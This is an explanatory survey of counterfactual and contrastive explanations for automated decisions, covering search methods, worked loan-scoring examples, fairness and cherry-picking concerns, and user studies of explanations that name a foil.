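Once an explainer knows the foil, it can search for an input that would have produced it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed an influential way to do this. In its main example, an applicant who was refused a loan learns that the bank would have approved it if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000.

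Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of this requires explaining the system's internal logic, which can involve millions of variables and which companies often want to keep secret. A counterfactual explanation only describes how the output depends on facts about the person.

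Wachter and colleagues were also responding to a legal dispute. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, which is not binding. They concluded that companies had to give a general overview of the system, not an explanation of each decision. They offered counterfactuals as a way to do more than the law required.

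The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since read the law more generously. Its judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. It adds that it could be appropriate to tell them how far a change in their data would have altered the result, but that simply handing over an algorithm is not enough. This supports counterfactual explanations without making them compulsory. A single counterfactual might not be enough either, because it mentions only the data it changes.

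### The search

Training adjusts a model's weights. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, in the following steps:

1. Choose a target output, y′, such as a score that is high enough for a loan.
2. Start from a random input, x′, and adjust it to make λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) as small as possible.
3. Increase λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target.
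4. Do all of this again from other random starting points and keep the best result.

Here x is the original input and f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input x′. The first term measures how far that output is from the target, and the second measures how far the changed input is from the original. λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. If λ is small, the search barely changes the input and misses the target, whereas if λ is large, the search has to reach the target and picks the closest input that does. The search uses random restarts because it can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

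The distance term also helps meet Lipton's requirement, quoted by Miller, that the fact and the foil have a "largely similar history", so that the differences stand out. A successful applicant with twice the income, no debts and a different job would differ from the refused one in too many ways for any single difference to stand out.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant the score 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt − 1, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. The bank approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 20 scores 1.2 − 1.0 − 1 = −0.8. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), her probability of approval is 0.31.

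She could reach a score of 0 by earning 20 more, since 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, or by owing 16 less, since 16 × 0.05 = 0.8. Changing both is a shorter route, measured as straight-line distance on a graph of income against debt. The applicants who score exactly 0 form a straight line on this graph, and the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle. Along this path, income and debt change in the ratio 0.04 to −0.05. To raise the score by 0.8, we multiply both numbers by 0.8/(0.04² + 0.05²), or about 195. She would then earn about 7.8 more and owe about 9.8 less, a distance of 12.5.

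As λ increases, Wachter and colleagues' search approaches the same answer. In the table, the model's output is the score, the target is 0, and the distance measure is squared straight-line distance.

| λ | Change in income | Change in debt | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2.3 | −2.8 | −0.57 |
| 1,000 | +6.3 | −7.8 | −0.16 |
| 10,000 | +7.6 | −9.5 | −0.02 |
| 100,000 | +7.8 | −9.7 | −0.002 |

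The score gets closer to 0 but never reaches it, because the distance term always pulls the input back a little. So the bank would still refuse the applicant in the last row. The explainer should aim slightly past the threshold and run the model on the new input to check the result. Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example has a similar gap. They asked what would give a patient a risk score of 0.5, and the inputs they found scored 0.51.

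The answer is also specific to this applicant. An income of 50 is enough for her, but someone with that income and debts of 40 would score −1. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can always find new feature values that guarantee a different output whatever the other features are. Counterfactual explanations usually guarantee only that the output changes if the rest of the input stays the same.

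### Aiming at the foil when there are several alternatives

Suppose the bank refers applicants who score between −0.3 and 0 to a human adviser. The nearest input with a different output then gets a referral, and it has only 4.9 more income and 6.1 less debt. This is a poor answer for an applicant who asked why the bank refused her rather than approving her, because she could make both changes and still not get a loan.

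Amgoud and Cooper report that researchers usually define a counterfactual as the closest input with a different outcome, without specifying which outcome. That input may not produce the foil, as their own example shows. A classifier suggests where to take a friend, based on the temperature and what the friend likes doing. On a hot day it always suggests the beach. If the friend likes reading, changing the weather to mild or freezing changes the suggestion to the cinema. But a counterfactual that answers "Why the beach rather than the mountains?" must change both the weather and the friend's hobby, because the classifier suggests the mountains only for climbers in mild weather and skiers in freezing weather.

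Wachter and colleagues' formula can handle this because it includes a target. In *Why Here and Not There?*, Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022) generalize the formula so that its first term can be any measure of how far the model's prediction is from a named alternative, which doesn't have to be a class. They apply this to programs that turn complicated data into points on a two-dimensional map, where a user might ask why a point landed here and not there. In one test, they simulated a fault in one of 29 pressure sensors in a water network, which made one set of readings land far from the others. They then searched for changes to those readings that would move their point to the position of each normal point. Added together, the suggested changes were largest for the faulty sensor.

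For a classifier, the search has to make the foil's score higher than every other label's, not just the fact's. Suppose a picture scores 5 for "spider", 4 for "beetle" and 1 for "bee", and the user's foil is "bee". A change that only lowers the "spider" score to 0 would put "bee" ahead of "spider", but the model would then answer "beetle". The logit difference between fact and foil can therefore change sign without the foil becoming the output.

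### How counterfactual and contrastive explanations differ

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations. According to *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024), a counterfactual explanation describes which past events would have produced the foil, not why the fact occurred instead.

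Buçinca and colleagues point out that the distinction blurs when there are only two classes. If the bank can only approve or refuse, the foil of a refusal has to be approval, so any change that prevents the refusal also produces the foil. With three or more classes, a change can prevent the fact without producing the foil, as with the referral. An explanation based on that change is still counterfactual, but it doesn't answer the contrastive question.

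Even with two classes, a contrastive explanation can differ from a counterfactual one. On Miller's definition, the answer to "Why refused rather than approved?" would include both income and debt, because both helped cause the refusal and both could help cause an approval. A counterfactual explanation could mention only the income of £50,000. This would be true, but the applicant might conclude that her debts didn't matter.

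### Two other ways of using a foil

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from medicine. A doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because the patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The missing symptoms are *pertinent negatives*, features whose absence the diagnosis depends on. The cough, cold and fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia, are *pertinent positives*.

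Dhurandhar and colleagues find pertinent negatives by searching for the smallest addition to an input that would change a neural network's label. For a handwritten 3, the addition was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made the network label the digit a 5. The explanation is that the network labels the digit a 3 partly because the line is absent. They find pertinent positives with a separate search for a small part of the image that is enough by itself for the network to label it a 3.

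The flu example has a clear foil, but the method doesn't let the user choose one. Its search tries to raise the highest score among all the other labels above the score for the original label, so it finds whichever alternative is easiest to reach. A user who thought the 3 was an 8 would still learn about the line that makes it a 5. The researchers could fix this by having the search raise the score for "8" above all the others.

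*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that uses a decision tree, a simple model that sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions. The method generates or selects inputs similar to the original and records the model's output for each. It then trains the tree to separate the foil from all other outputs. Each endpoint of the tree is a *leaf*. The method finds the leaf that contains the original input and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil. The explanation consists of the rules that lead to the second leaf but not the first.

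For the bank, such a tree might give the rule that the model approves applicants with an income of at least 40 and debts of at most 12. This rule covers a group of applicants, whereas Wachter and colleagues' search returns a single changed input. The rule may be easier to understand, but it describes the tree, not the model. Across three standard datasets and four types of model, the trees' agreement with the models averaged 0.93 out of 1. The explanations contained 1.33 rules on average. For some patients in the diabetes data, the method found no difference between fact and foil.

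The nearest leaf can also be a bad choice, since it may cover only a few inputs or classify them poorly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest giving more weight to accurate leaves, though this makes explanations longer. They used the model's runner-up class as the foil in all their tests, and recognised that this shortcut might miss the contrast a user wants.

### Changes that people cannot see

Researchers were already searching for small changes that switch a model's output, in order to fool the model. An *adversarial* change to an image can be almost invisible to people yet make a classifier give a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues mention DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

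An adversarial change satisfies the formula, since the model gives the target output and the new input is very close to the old one. It also reveals something true about the model, which is useful to someone who wants to know how easily it makes mistakes. But it doesn't help a user who asks why the model labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle". The two pictures are nearly identical, as Lipton's requirement suggests they should be, but the difference doesn't stand out to a person.

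Wachter and colleagues suggest this happens because the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real images. They conclude that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is. In 2017 they thought researchers needed a better description of what real images look like before relying on counterfactual explanations of image classifiers.

To address this, Dhurandhar and colleagues use an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress inputs and then reconstruct them. It makes larger errors on inputs unlike those it learned from, so they add the reconstruction error to the quantity that the search minimises. This steers the search towards realistic images, provided there is enough data to train the autoencoder. In another experiment, they had too few brain scans to do this. An alternative is to search among a model's internal states instead of changing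 pixels directly.

### Inputs that could not exist

A similar problem is easier to spot in tables of personal data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0.

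They fixed this by running the search twice, once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and keeping the closer result. The search then gave one student a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4, because exam scores vary over a much wider range than grades and a small change in grades could have the same effect as a large change in exam scores. After they scaled each feature by how much it varies in the data, the search changed the grades little or not at all. In the diabetes example, they also kept each feature within its range in the training data.

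These fixes deal with one feature at a time, so they would still allow impossible combinations, such as a 21-year-old with twelve pregnancies, if each value appeared somewhere in the data. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the nearest training example with a different label instead of inventing an input. It also withholds the explanation when the training data contains too few similar examples, since the model's behaviour there may not mean much.

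A real example is sure to be a possible input, but it may be further from the original and differ from it in many ways at once, so the user may not know which difference mattered. Zhu and colleagues also choose examples by their label in the data, not by the model's output. If the model gets an example wrong, that example may not be a counterfactual for the model. A system for answering contrastive questions could avoid this problem by looking for the nearest real example to which the model gives the *foil*, the class the user asked about.

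### Features that a person cannot change

A possible counterfactual may still be useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues note that it might depend on a fact that is correct and that the person can't change. An explainer can hold such features constant during the search. If the loan applicant's income can't change, for example, she would need to reduce her debts from 20 to 4. The explainer can also show several counterfactuals and let the user pick one that suits her.

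But fixing a feature can hide something the user ought to know. In the law school example, the final counterfactuals for the two Black students changed both their exam scores and their race, to white. The students can't act on a change of race, but it shows that the model's predictions depended on race, which someone contesting a decision would need to know. Wachter and colleagues warn against treating a counterfactual that doesn't change race as evidence that race was irrelevant, since the white students' counterfactuals left race alone even though they came from the same model.

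Many methods still leave these concerns out. Artelt and colleagues note that the standard formula does not account for whether a change is plausible or achievable, although they cite other work that deals with both. Amgoud and Cooper write that most explainers still search for the closest input, and that researchers have proposed further requirements, such as offering several different counterfactuals. Zhu and colleagues care about realistic examples, but for simplicity they let every feature change in their experiments.

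### Changes that would have side effects

The formula treats features as independent, but in practice one change often leads to another. Suppose the loan applicant can only earn more by taking a job that requires a car, and that every extra £1,000 of income comes with £400 of new debt. Each extra £1,000 then raises her score by 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. She would need to earn £40,000 more, twice the increase in the counterfactual.

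One remedy is to search with a causal model of how the features affect each other. Wachter and colleagues chose not to require this, since accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that it is reasonable to treat the features as independent when someone is checking their data for mistakes. If the bank had recorded the applicant's income wrongly, correcting it would not add to her debt.

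Whether ignoring causal links is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. The bank's model receives only two numbers, and it would have approved an application with an income of 50 and debts of 20, however hard it would be for this applicant to reach those figures. This correctly answers a question about the model, but it is bad advice for the applicant. A researcher who needs a second input for an experiment on the model can also ignore the side effects, because nobody has to act on the change. The model must still be able to handle the input normally, or the experiment may pick up its reaction to a strange input as well as the difference between fact and foil.

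## Choosing among many valid counterfactuals

The loan applicant could have got her loan by earning £20,000 more, by owing £16,000 less, or by making smaller changes to both. The explainer's distance measure usually determines which of these it gives her. Wachter and colleagues' measure divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adds up the results. If income typically varies by £15,000 and debt by £4,000, four reasonable measures select four different explanations.

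| Distance measure | Change in income | Change in debt |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | +7.8 | −9.8 |
| Sum of the changes | none | −16 |
| Straight-line distance, each change divided by its spread | +18 | −1.6 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its spread | +20 | none |

The plain sum is 16 for the debt change and 20 for the income change, so the debt change is smaller. Dividing by the spreads gives 16/4 = 4 for debt and 20/15 = 1.3 for income, which makes the income change smaller. All four explanations are true of the same model and have the same foil, approval.

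The plain sum depends on the units. If the bank recorded debts in hundreds of pounds, the debt change would count as 160 and the same measure would select the income change. Dividing by the spread solves this problem, but the spread is calculated from other people's data, so two banks with the same model and different customers could give this applicant different explanations. Incomes may also vary a lot across the population even if she can't easily change hers.

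Counting how many features change doesn't settle the matter either, because the income change and the debt change each alter one feature.

### Methods and models that disagree

Even with one model and one distance measure, a search can return different counterfactuals depending on its random starting point. The differences between methods can be even larger. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier findings that methods often return widely different counterfactuals for the same input, particularly when they are designed for different qualities.

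Methods can also produce different counterfactuals when they optimise for the same qualities. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, tried several ways of combining two goals, closeness to the original input and resemblance to typical members of the other class. One search minimised a weighted sum of the two. Another looked for the closest input that was typical enough, and another for the most typical input that was close enough. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data. The test used only one input from each of two datasets, so it shows that the way the goals are combined can matter, but not how often it does.

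Which counterfactuals are valid also depends on the model, and a bank can often train several that are about equally accurate. Suppose one of them scores applicants as 0.05 × income − 0.02 × debt − 1.9. Our applicant's score is again −0.8, so she is again refused. An extra £20,000 of income would get her the loan under either model. Paying off £16,000 of debt would work only under the original model. Under the new one, even paying off all her debts would not be enough.

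Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, were early to study this problem. They generated counterfactuals for one credit model and checked whether these also worked for other models with similar error rates. Two of their methods looked for small changes, and a third used an autoencoder to stay close to realistic data. The autoencoder's counterfactuals worked for other models more often in nearly all tests, but they required larger changes.

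One example shows why the larger changes may be worth making. To get a better prediction for someone with a history of late payments, one of the small-change methods reduced the number of payments 30–59 days late from three to two, but raised the number 60–89 days late from zero to two. The autoencoder method set all the late-payment counts to zero.

Whether another model matters depends on what the applicant wants to know. A model the bank didn't use is irrelevant to why it refused her. But if she plans to apply again, another model matters because the bank may have changed its model by then. Pawelczyk and colleagues were concerned with applicants who reapply.

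A bank may also use several models together. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, give an example with three models, two of which refuse an applicant, so the majority vote is a refusal. A counterfactual that changes one refusing model's decision may not change the other's. Their method therefore chooses the decision and the counterfactuals together. It records which models disagree and which counterfactuals fail on which models, then selects a group of models and counterfactuals without such conflicts.

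### Offering several counterfactuals

One option is to give the user several counterfactuals instead of choosing one. Laugel and colleagues support this because users' needs are rarely known. The set should be diverse, since five nearly identical suggestions are little better than one.

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, makes diversity part of the search. It belongs to a family of methods that look for *k* counterfactuals at once. In a simple version, the search minimises

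d(x, e₁) + … + d(x, eₖ) − μ × div(e₁, …, eₖ)

Here d is again the distance from the original input, x, and each e is an input that gets a different output. The function div measures how far apart the counterfactuals are, and μ sets the weight given to diversity.

Suppose the bank wants two counterfactuals and measures distance by dividing each change by its feature's spread and adding the results. If μ is below 0.5, the search returns the £20,000 income change twice. Between 0.5 and 1, it returns the income change and the debt change. Above 1, moving the counterfactuals apart improves the score more than moving them away from the applicant worsens it, so the search keeps raising the income unless the bank sets a limit.

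The counterfactuals in a diverse set also have to differ in a way that fits the question. Laugel and colleagues mention a method that varies the output class as well as the input. This would not help someone who has already named a foil and needs only the input contrast to vary.

### What axioms can settle

Another response is to state the requirements for explanations as axioms and work out which of them are compatible. Amgoud and Cooper set out nine axioms and prove that no explainer can satisfy any of seven combinations of them. All seven combinations include *Success*, which requires at least one explanation for every question. Without Success, the remaining axioms are compatible, because an explainer that never returned an explanation would satisfy all the others.

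The axioms separate five types of counterfactual explanation. Success is compatible with the axioms for only two of them.

| What the explanation lists | Axioms that define the type | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Values that every input with this output has | Coreness, Non-Triviality | No |
| Values of this input that, if all replaced by any others, would change its output | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | No |
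| Values that rule out this output for any input | Strong Validity | Yes |
| Values new to this input that rule out its output for any input | Novelty, Strong Validity | No |
| Values new to this input that would change its output | Novelty, Weak Validity | Yes |

For the loan applicant, "an income of 50" belongs in the last row, because it works given her current debts. "An income of 50 and debts of 4" also meets the stricter standard in the row above, since these are the model's only two features. The first two rows are no use to her, because an income other than 30 would not guarantee approval. It could have been 25, for example.

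Amgoud and Cooper think explanations from the first two rows suit people better where they exist, because they tend to be short. But they will rarely be possible with features like income, which can go down as well as up.

Nearly all existing methods, including those based on distance, produce explanations of the last type. Within that type, the axioms allow any ranking that puts valid counterfactuals above invalid ones, so they don't determine whether to tell the applicant about her income or her debts. They also require only a different output, not a specific foil. The last row could easily be changed to require the foil, because Amgoud and Cooper assume that the classifier gives every output for at least one input.

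### Cherry-picking

A bank that has several valid explanations may choose the one that suits it. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man, even though that explanation changes only one feature and he claims to prefer explanations that change fewer.

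In Hinns and colleagues' definition of cherry-picking, the provider's models and methods produce a set of candidate explanations. A *utility function* ranks them, for example by closeness or the number of features changed, with a rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if another candidate ranks above it. The definition works only if the provider fixes the ranking independently of the results. Otherwise, a bank whose actual ranking always put explanations involving gender last would never count as cherry-picking.

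A dishonest provider can therefore look at the candidates before announcing how it ranks them. In another example, an applicant has five candidate explanations, and the one with the fewest changes alters her income and gender. If the provider instead ranks them by straight-line distance on rescaled features, the best candidate changes her income, age and type of employment but not her gender. Both rankings are standard, and the two candidates are almost equally close, with distances of 1.044 and 1.025.

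How much an outside auditor can detect depends on access:

- **With the code, models, random seeds and stated ranking**, the auditor can repeat the procedure and check whether each explanation really comes first. The auditor still can't tell whether the provider tried other procedures and kept quiet about them.
- **With some of these missing**, the auditor has to estimate what the procedure could have produced, and ordinary variation can hide deliberate selection.
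- **With only the explanations**, detection is nearly impossible unless the auditor knows that the model is simple. For example, if a bank uses a linear model, it can't truthfully tell one applicant that a higher income alone would have got her the loan and another that a *lower* income alone would have.

Hinns and colleagues tested the first two situations on Adult, a standard dataset of personal records. They generated ten candidate counterfactuals for each person with a random version of DiCE, which replaces the person's feature values with other people's until the model's output changes. The simulated provider avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

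When the provider claimed to choose the closest candidate, the auditor caught the deception within ten cases. When it claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, the first ten cases looked fine, but eight of the first 100 explanations changed more features than the stated rule allowed. This is fairly encouraging for an auditor who has full access and can check enough cases.

The results were worse when the auditor didn't know the random seeds. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other only the non-sensitive ones. The restricted run changed fewer features on average in 25 pairs, so a provider that hides sensitive features may even appear to give better explanations.

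However, these comparisons used only average quality scores. An auditor who can run the code could also count how often sensitive features appear. If 5% of honest explanations changed someone's sex or marital status, independently of one another, the chance of seeing no such changes in 500 explanations would be less than one in a billion. This test wouldn't work for an auditor who sees only the explanations and doesn't know what rate to expect.

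Hinns and colleagues recommend that industries agree in advance on rankings, methods and random seeds, which would give providers fewer explanations to choose from. But an agreed ranking could still favour explanations that are useless for challenging a decision.

### Changing the outcome or contesting it

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two things an applicant might want. *Recourse* means learning how to get a better decision in future. *Contestability* means having information she can use to demand that the bank revoke, or at least review, the decision it has already made.

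They argue that one counterfactual can't be expected to both reveal discrimination and give good advice. The features that could reveal discrimination, such as race in the law school example, are usually ones people can't change, so a method that finds good advice will tend to miss them.

The closest counterfactual should therefore have no special status when someone contests a decision. In Huang and Grote's example, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They think Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if a distance measure ranks the one about experience as closer.

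Huang and Grote's argument holds in a version of the loan case where the bank's model also uses gender. Suppose the model subtracts 0.9 from every woman's score, and the fixed deduction falls from 1 to 0.1. Our applicant still scores −0.8, and the income and debt changes that would get her the loan are the same as before. But if her application had listed her as a man, she would have scored 0.1 and got the loan. This gender change reveals the discrimination but doesn't help with her next application. The income change gives her a way to get a loan, but she wouldn't learn from it that the model discriminates.

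A smaller penalty makes the discrimination harder to find. Suppose the model subtracts 0.5 from everyone's score and another 0.5 from women's. The applicant scores −0.8 again, but as a man she would score −0.3. The bank would still refuse her, so changing her gender alone no longer gives a counterfactual. Yet a man with her debts would need an income of only £37,500 to be approved, while she needs £50,000.

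She can discover this only by comparing two counterfactuals. An explanation such as "You needed £50,000, but a man with your debts needed £37,500" shows her both how to get the loan and why she should complain, which a single counterfactual can't do.

In some cases, one counterfactual is enough. In one of Huang and Grote's own examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio she needed, she may notice that she already meets it. The same explanation would have been useful advice if the records had been right. A feature can also be both improper to use and changeable, as when a bank uses postcodes as a proxy for race and the applicant could move.

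Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The loan applicant could submit the same application with a different gender, then try both genders at several incomes. She would then choose the input contrast as well as the foil. This would make it harder for the bank to hide an unfavourable explanation, though she would need to know what to test. She may need to test combinations of features, since an applicant might face discrimination as a Black woman but not as a Black man or a white woman. With *n* suspect features that each have one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, or 1,023 for ten features.

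The limit on queries is meant to protect personal data and the model. If the bank returned exact scores, four well-chosen queries would be enough to work out the whole loan model with gender included. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people case workers to help them decide what to ask. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected because of a personality test. He knew about his condition but might not have realised it was relevant to the test.

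## User studies of explanations that name a foil

A loan applicant may like an explanation and trust the bank more after reading it, yet still not understand why the bank refused her. A user study therefore has to separate several effects. *Preference* is which explanation people like better. *Trust* is how willing they are to rely on the system, which is good only if the system is trustworthy. *Understanding* is how well they know what the system does and why, although many researchers only ask people how well they think they understand. *Decision accuracy* is how often people reach the right answer with the system's help, and *learning* is how much they have improved when they later work without it.

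### Explaining the difference from a likely human choice

Buçinca and colleagues tested learning and accuracy with a task in which people choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The system has four modules:

1. The *task model* recommends an exercise, which is the fact. It scores how well each exercise fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an exercise scientist's choices.
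2. The *human model* predicts what an ordinary person would choose, which becomes the foil. It scores exercises in the same way, but its weights come from 100 choices by 20 people without expert training.
3. The *contrast module* finds the respects in which the fact is better than the foil, and those in which it is worse.
4. The *presentation module*, which uses the language model GPT-4, turns this into sentences and adds everyday knowledge, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

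The system recommends pilates for Natalie. It says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for her flexibility. The ordinary explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call *unilateral*, instead lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the option of doing it indoors in a group.

The task model scores each exercise by adding up terms, one for each way the exercise might suit the character. The contrast module subtracts the foil's terms from the fact's, so anything that counts equally for both exercises cancels out, as Lipton's difference condition requires. The remaining terms add up to the difference between the two scores. The module needs only one input, Natalie's description, because the task model scores every exercise for her and each score is a sum. A neural network's logit difference is also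 one score minus another, but it isn't already divided into terms that people can read.

The human model and the task model picked the same exercise for 60% of 50 new characters. In those cases, the system used the human model's second choice as the foil but still told participants that "many people" would choose it. In a separate check, the predicted foil matched the task model's own runner-up about 63% of the time, so using the runner-up as a shortcut would have given a different foil in more than a third of cases.

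### What participants learned

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 628. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 questions under one of five conditions, then five more alone. One group had no AI, and another saw unilateral explanations. A third group saw contrastive explanations with predicted foils, and a fourth saw them with foils picked at random. The fifth group made a choice first, and the explanation used that choice as the foil.

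The table shows final test scores, adjusted for people's scores on the first test. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Condition | Correct on the final test | *d* compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Unilateral | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) |
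| Contrastive, own choice as foil | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) |

Predicted foils led to significantly more learning than unilateral explanations, with an effect size of 0.35 (0.11 to 0.60). The difference was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. The advantage over random foils was smaller, at 0.26 (0.02 to 0.50), and only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that random foils did fairly well because most of the seven exercises suited the characters in some way. A randomly chosen medical treatment would probably be a much worse foil.

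The comparisons with the group that had no AI help are less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the four groups that had AI help, which removed some of the weakest participants from those groups.

Accuracy on the 14 questions barely depended on the type of explanation. People got 58% right with unilateral explanations, 56% with predicted foils (*d* = −0.15, −0.39 to 0.10) and 57% when they chose first (*d* = −0.08, −0.32 to 0.16). People with no AI got 31% right. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14 questions, or 71%, so people would have done better if they had always followed it.

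When the AI was wrong, people also accepted its suggestion just as often with contrastive explanations that used a predicted foil as with unilateral ones, 58% of the time. This was a hard test for the contrastive explanations, because the foil in these cases was also wrong and usually worse than the AI's suggestion. Among people who rejected the suggestion, those who had seen a foil were more likely to choose that exercise than people in the unilateral group, even if the foil was random.

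Asking people to choose first gives the system their actual foil, but it led to no more learning than predicting the foil did. People who chose first learned slightly less, though the difference was not significant. They also felt less competent, less free to decide and less connected to the AI, a measure that included trust. This is an argument for predicting the foil, although the comparison isn't perfect, because people whose first choice agreed with the AI's had no foil to discuss and so saw a unilateral explanation.

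How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, and people who felt closer to the AI learned very slightly less. Those people were more accurate overall, but they also followed more of the AI's bad advice.

The experiment measured learning about exercise, not understanding of the AI. For example, the simulated AI took its four wrong suggestions from the human model, but the explanations justified them using the expert's weights. Such an explanation could be accurate about the exercises without giving the reason for the suggestion, so a person could learn from it without finding out why the system chose P rather than Q.

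### Using a foil to filter an agent's reasons

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) starts from programs whose reasons are already explicit. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has goals, plans for reaching them, and conditions that determine which plans it can use. An explanation of its action can include three kinds of reason: goals it was pursuing, things it believed, and options it preferred to others.

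In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, make some in Ann's office if she is there, or buy some from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six reasons:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
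- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Winikoff's method uses the foil to select which reasons to include in an explanation. The agent's goals and plans form a tree, and the method finds the point where the branches leading to the fact and the foil separate. It drops goals and conditions above that point because they apply to both actions, but keeps the reasons for the choice made there. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, assuming that the asker would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising. For the question "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two reasons remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that one.

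When the asker doesn't name a foil, the method finds every action the agent could have taken instead at that stage. It then keeps any reason that would appear in the answer for at least one of these foils. This is cautious, but it can undo the filtering. In the coffee example, the agent could have started by getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office or going to the shop. Applying the rules with the shop as the foil brings back all six reasons, so the answer for an unstated foil is the same as the full answer. Even someone who asks about the shop is told that Ann was out, which is irrelevant to choosing the kitchen over the shop.

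Explanations can be much shorter when the foil is stated. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared full answers with contrastive ones. Once the full answer had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same as the full answer grew.

### Preference and trust

Winikoff then tested these answers on people recruited through Prolific. He received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. Each person read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side.

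| What the system did | Reasons in the contrastive answer | Number of reasons, full and contrastive | Which answer people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | 5 and 1 | Contrastive |
| Mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | 3 and 1 | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | 4 and 1 | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | 4 and 1 | Full |
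| Gave supplies to a first responder | It was there with the supplies and had not delivered them | 7 and 3 | No significant preference |
| Flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | 7 and 2 | No significant preference |

Winikoff suggests that a mismatched foil explains the result for the spatula. The foil in the contrastive answer was tossing the pancake, so the answer left out that the first side was ready. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then, instead of waiting, would need that reason. The answer didn't mention tossing either, so readers couldn't tell what the foil was.

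The charging station case fits this suggestion too. The contrastive answer did name charging the battery as its foil, but the drone had just accepted a request to guide a responder, so people probably wondered why it was leaving instead of helping. They could learn that the battery was low only from the full answer. This reading is plausible for both cases, but nobody asked the participants which foil they had in mind. A follow-up could collect their foils first, much as Besch and Gerstenberg did with their vignettes.

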